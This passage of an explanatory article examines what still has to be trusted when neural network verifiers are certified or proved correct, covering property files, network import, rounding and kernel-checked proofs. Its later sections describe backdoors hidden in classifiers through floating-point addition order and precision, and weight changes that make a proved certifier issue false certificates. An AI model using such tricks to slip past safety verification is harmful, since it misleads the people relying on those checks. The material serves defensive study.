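Of the two leading tools, α,β-CROWN already has logging, which Duong and colleagues added, but vibecheck's developers would have to add it to their own branch-and-bound solver. For cases closed by splitting ReLUs, the solver might only need to record each one. APTPchecker could then test vibecheck's "safe" answers without anyone having to review the code that Claude wrote.

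## What still has to be trusted on each route

If vibecheck emitted a certificate with every "safe" answer, or if someone proved its code correct, a bug in its search could no longer cause a false "safe" answer. The answer would still depend on everything else between the property file and the deployed network. The table lists these components roughly in the order a query reaches them.

| Component | What can go wrong | Which route removes it from the trusted base? |
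|---|---|---|
| Property parser | It reads a different property from the one in the file | Neither so far |
| Network import | It produces different weights or layers | Neither so far |
| Definition of the network | The theorem describes the wrong function | Neither |
| Search code | It skips a case | Both |
| Verifier's own arithmetic | Rounding makes a bound too tight | Both, if the final check is exact or its proof covers rounding |
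| Proof kernel | It accepts a false proof | Neither |
| Code extraction | The exported program differs from the proved one | Neither, unless the kernel runs the program itself |
| Compiler | The machine code differs from the source | Certifying route for the solver, neither for the checker |
| Hardware running the verifier | It computes a wrong result | Certifying route for the solver, neither for the checker |
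| Deployed runtime | The network rounds differently from the one in the theorem | Neither, unless the theorem is about the deployed arithmetic |

The routes differ most in how much the compiler and hardware must be trusted. If a compiler bug or a faulty GPU corrupts a certifying solver's work, the checker rejects the bad certificate. In a verified verifier, one compiled program both does the search and gives the answer, so the same fault could produce a false "safe".

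"Neither so far" means that developers on either route could prove the component correct but apparently haven't done so for the standard file formats.

### Reading the property

The competition's properties are written in a language called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solvers ended up accepting incompatible variants of it, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). Version 1.0 also had no formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each query means), so nobody could prove that a tool read queries correctly.

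Version 2.0 has a grammar, a type system and a formal semantics, and Roy and colleagues wrote all three in the proof assistant Agda.

The main obstacle was that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation defined convolution in a single sentence, and that other entries referred readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. Roy and colleagues worked around this with a "network theory", which lists what a network format has to supply, including its number types and the function each network computes. They define VNN-LIB 2.0 for any format that supplies everything on the list. ONNX can't do this until it has a formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Until it is released, anyone who proves a theorem about an ONNX network has to write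 their own definition of its operations, and other people have to judge whether that definition is right.

VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with a shared parser written in C++. Sharing a parser should end many of the disagreements between tools, but a bug in it would affect all of them. Developers can prove a parser correct against the Agda version of the standard. In the 2026 competition, every regular-track benchmark had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, though Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered something they didn't recognize.

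The author of the property can also make a mistake before any parser sees it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give the example of a network that steers a car in a crosswind. To keep the car on the road, the network's output plus twice the current position reading, minus the previous reading, must stay between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the center. But the network receives readings rescaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. In those units, each reading lies between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the limits become

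2.75 < 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y < 5.25.

Someone who worked this out by hand could easily forget to shift the limits by 4, and a verifier would then prove the wrong property. The Vehicle compiler generates the solver's query, the training objective and the Agda statement from the version in meters. Users have to trust the compiler, but they don't have to judge whether three handwritten versions agree.

### The weight 0.1

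Importing a network can change whether a property is true. For example, the one-weight network y = 0.1x, with x between 0 and 1, satisfies the property y ≤ 0.1 if the weight is exactly one tenth.

A 32-bit network file can't store 0.1 exactly, so it stores the nearest 32-bit floating-point number, 13421773/134217728, or about 0.10000000149. At x = 1, the output is then slightly above 0.1, so the property fails. Of the roughly one billion 32-bit inputs between 0 and 1, only x = 1 violates the property, so random testing would almost certainly miss it.

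The result changes again if the program that reads the property also rounds its limit to 32 bits:

| Weight | Limit in the property | Arithmetic | Does y ≤ limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/10 | exact | Yes |
| 0.10000000149 | 1/10 | exact | No |
| 0.10000000149 | 0.10000000149 | 32-bit | Yes |

Many programs print the stored weight as "0.1" because that is the shortest decimal that identifies it. If an import program converts that text to the fraction 1/10, a verified verifier will report "safe", and a proved checker will accept a certificate for that result. Both results would be correct for the imported network. Decoding the bits directly into a fraction avoids the problem, and would have avoided it for the Isabelle network whose bias changed after a compiler update.

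VNN-LIB 2.0 makes part of this choice visible. Each query must give every input and output a number type, so users can see which arithmetic a safe answer assumes. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type. With the type float32, the network theory determines which number "0.1" stands for and how the network rounds. The type "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers. Roy and colleagues included it because many existing solvers work that way, and they state that the results may be unsound for the network that runs.

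### Counterexamples close to the limit

The competition's rules for counterexamples have to deal with the same small differences. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance changes the problem. Suppose a network computes y = x for x between 0 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another refuted it with a counterexample that the rules accept.

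The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input but keep a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output. The output tolerance protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the organizers' reference run in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. A counterexample that needs this tolerance can't refute another tool's "safe" answer, since that answer may be correct.

In the example with the weight 0.1, the reference run would return 0.10000000149 for x = 1. If the organizers' script compared this output with a limit of exactly 0.1, the counterexample would be valid, and a verifier that had answered "safe" after importing the weight as 1/10 would lose 150 points. If the script rounded the limit to 32 bits, the output would equal the limit and the safe answer would stand. Fixing the runtime version makes the decision repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so another runtime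 could decide such a case differently.

### Running a checker inside the proof kernel

Once developers have proved a checker correct, they still need to establish that it accepted a particular certificate. They can have the proof assistant's kernel evaluate the checker's definition step by step, or they can compile the checker to machine code and run it.

Lean can evaluate the checker in its kernel or run it as compiled code. If the kernel evaluates it, the result is an ordinary theorem, and users don't have to trust a compiler or code generator. Lean's native_decide runs compiled code instead and adds the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but a compiler bug could make a false statement look proved.

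A recent proof in geometry gives an idea of how demanding the kernel option is. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (Keller, 2026) studies how small a convex region can be if every curve of length one has to fit inside it after being moved, turned or flipped. One part of the proof shows that the area must be at least 0.239. Keller describes the relative positions of four particular curves with nine numbers (three angles and six shifts). A search program splits the range of positions into boxes until interval arithmetic can prove the area bound on each one. A network verifier that splits a nine-dimensional input region works in the same way.

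The resulting tree has 1,052,327 nodes, of which 526,164 are leaves. Verification took 3 hours 56 minutes on a machine with 64 logical processors, including exporting the proof and checking which axioms it uses. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and nobody has to trust the search program.

Verifying the certificate took nearly three times as long as finding it, which took 1 hour 24 minutes. Lammich's compiled SAT checker needed only 6% of the solver's computing time, but the problems are too different for a close comparison.

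Keller's verification averaged about 0.027 seconds per leaf. At that rate, the 1.46 million leaves from Marabou's 2022 experiment would take about 11 hours on the same machine. The actual time would probably be longer, because each of Keller's leaves involves polynomials in 12 variables, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons. The time per leaf can vary a lot even within one project. Keller's proof of an upper bound on the area has 12,663 leaves but took 59 minutes, about ten times as long per leaf.

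Kernel evaluation is better suited to checking certificates than to running a complete verified verifier. With a certificate, the kernel handles only the final tree. A verifier running inside the kernel would also have to search for that tree, including failed attempts, without fast hardware arithmetic. TorchLean's kernel-checked proofs also have to avoid that arithmetic.

Developers who want both speed and a small trusted base can use a compiler that has been proved correct, as was done for the SAT checker cake_lpr. Nobody appears to have done this for a neural network checker. With every option, the kernel could still have bugs, but users can guard against them by exporting the proof to a second kernel that other people wrote.

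### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

A verifier can make no calculation errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted two verifiers' safety results. Szász and colleagues later distinguished theoretical soundness, which requires a verifier's bounds to contain the exact, real-number output, from practical soundness, which requires them to contain every output the deployed network can produce.

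The two differ because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. One test neuron from Szász and colleagues adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In single precision, adding from left to right gives 512, which is also the exact answer. If 2²⁴ comes first, adding each 1 leaves the sum unchanged, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic that follows the first order returns [512, 512], which does not contain 0.

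Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the deployed network's order of additions, precision and rounding. They also prove that this guarantee can fail if the order is unknown or changes between runs. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

For their experiments, they added such neurons to a digit classifier as triggers for a backdoor. Its accuracy was 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. One version was active when PyTorch ran on a GPU with one image at a time, but inactive with batches of ten. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images:

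| What activates the backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, the 512 ones | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is the strongest evidence because that backdoor became active in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit runs. The version with 512 ones stayed inactive in all eight tested environments, so in that case the verifiers missed a behavior that was possible but that nobody had observed.

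Neither certificates nor a proved algorithm would have ruled out the backdoor. A checker using exact fractions would add the same numbers, get 512 and accept the certificate. The checker's theorem would still be true, because it is about real numbers. To rule out the backdoor, the theorem has to be about the arithmetic the deployed network uses.

One way to get such a theorem is to bound the rounding error for every possible order of addition. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, the standard bound is about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. The test neuron adds 514 numbers whose absolute values total about 2²⁵, so its output could differ from 512 by up to about 1,026. That range includes 0, so a verifier using this bound would have taken the backdoor into account. But such wide bounds can also make true properties impossible to prove.

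### Attacking a certifier with a correctness proof

Murray showed that the gap affects the Dafny robustness certifier, even though it computes with exact fractions and has a correctness proof. On its three ordinary classifiers, the false certificates Murray found involved distances of 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search around the certified test images at the normal distances found no false certificates.

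Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights as an attacker might, adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But near one million, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses small differences between inputs. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because Murray found another image within the certified distance that the 32-bit network classified differently. Similar changes to the clothing and photo classifiers gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The search was incomplete, so there may be more.

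Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error over the whole region to εL, the largest change that the Lipschitz constant allows, and requires the margin between the scores to exceed the sum. The certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted.

Its theorem still assumes that the runtime rounds to the nearest number and that the network's activations introduce no rounding of their own, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. Murray extended the theory to runtimes that replace extremely small numbers with zero, but only on paper. The theorem covers the deployed arithmetic but not the Python program that applies the test.

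### Verifying the network's code

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of a mathematical description of it. This catches errors that a real-number proof would miss. For example, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always increases on the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* evaluates eight tools that can reason about such details, but they are far from ready for whole networks. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools on average answered 11% of the 912 problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct answers, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo was the only tool to give wrong "safe" answers, which it did on ten problems.

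The tools did best on single layers. On 331 problems adapted from VNN-COMP, CBMC solved 80 and the other tools solved none. ESBMC's 2025 version later got 231 of the 912 problems right and ten wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong, but only 114 right.

This approach fits small devices best, because the device can run the same C program that the tool verifies. Users still have to trust the verification tool, the C compiler and the mathematical library. On a GPU, the order of additions can also vary. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, including how the runtime splits sums, merges operations and schedules work. The tool FPRev can determine the order a particular system uses, and some libraries enforce a repeatable order but run more slowly as a result.

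Networks that use only integers avoid the ordering problem, because integer sums come out the same in any order as long as they don't overflow. Cordeiro and colleagues note that 8-bit integers are already common in compressed networks. But verifying these networks takes different methods from the real-number ones in Marabou and α,β-CROWN, so developers would need new checkers or new correctness proofs for those methods.
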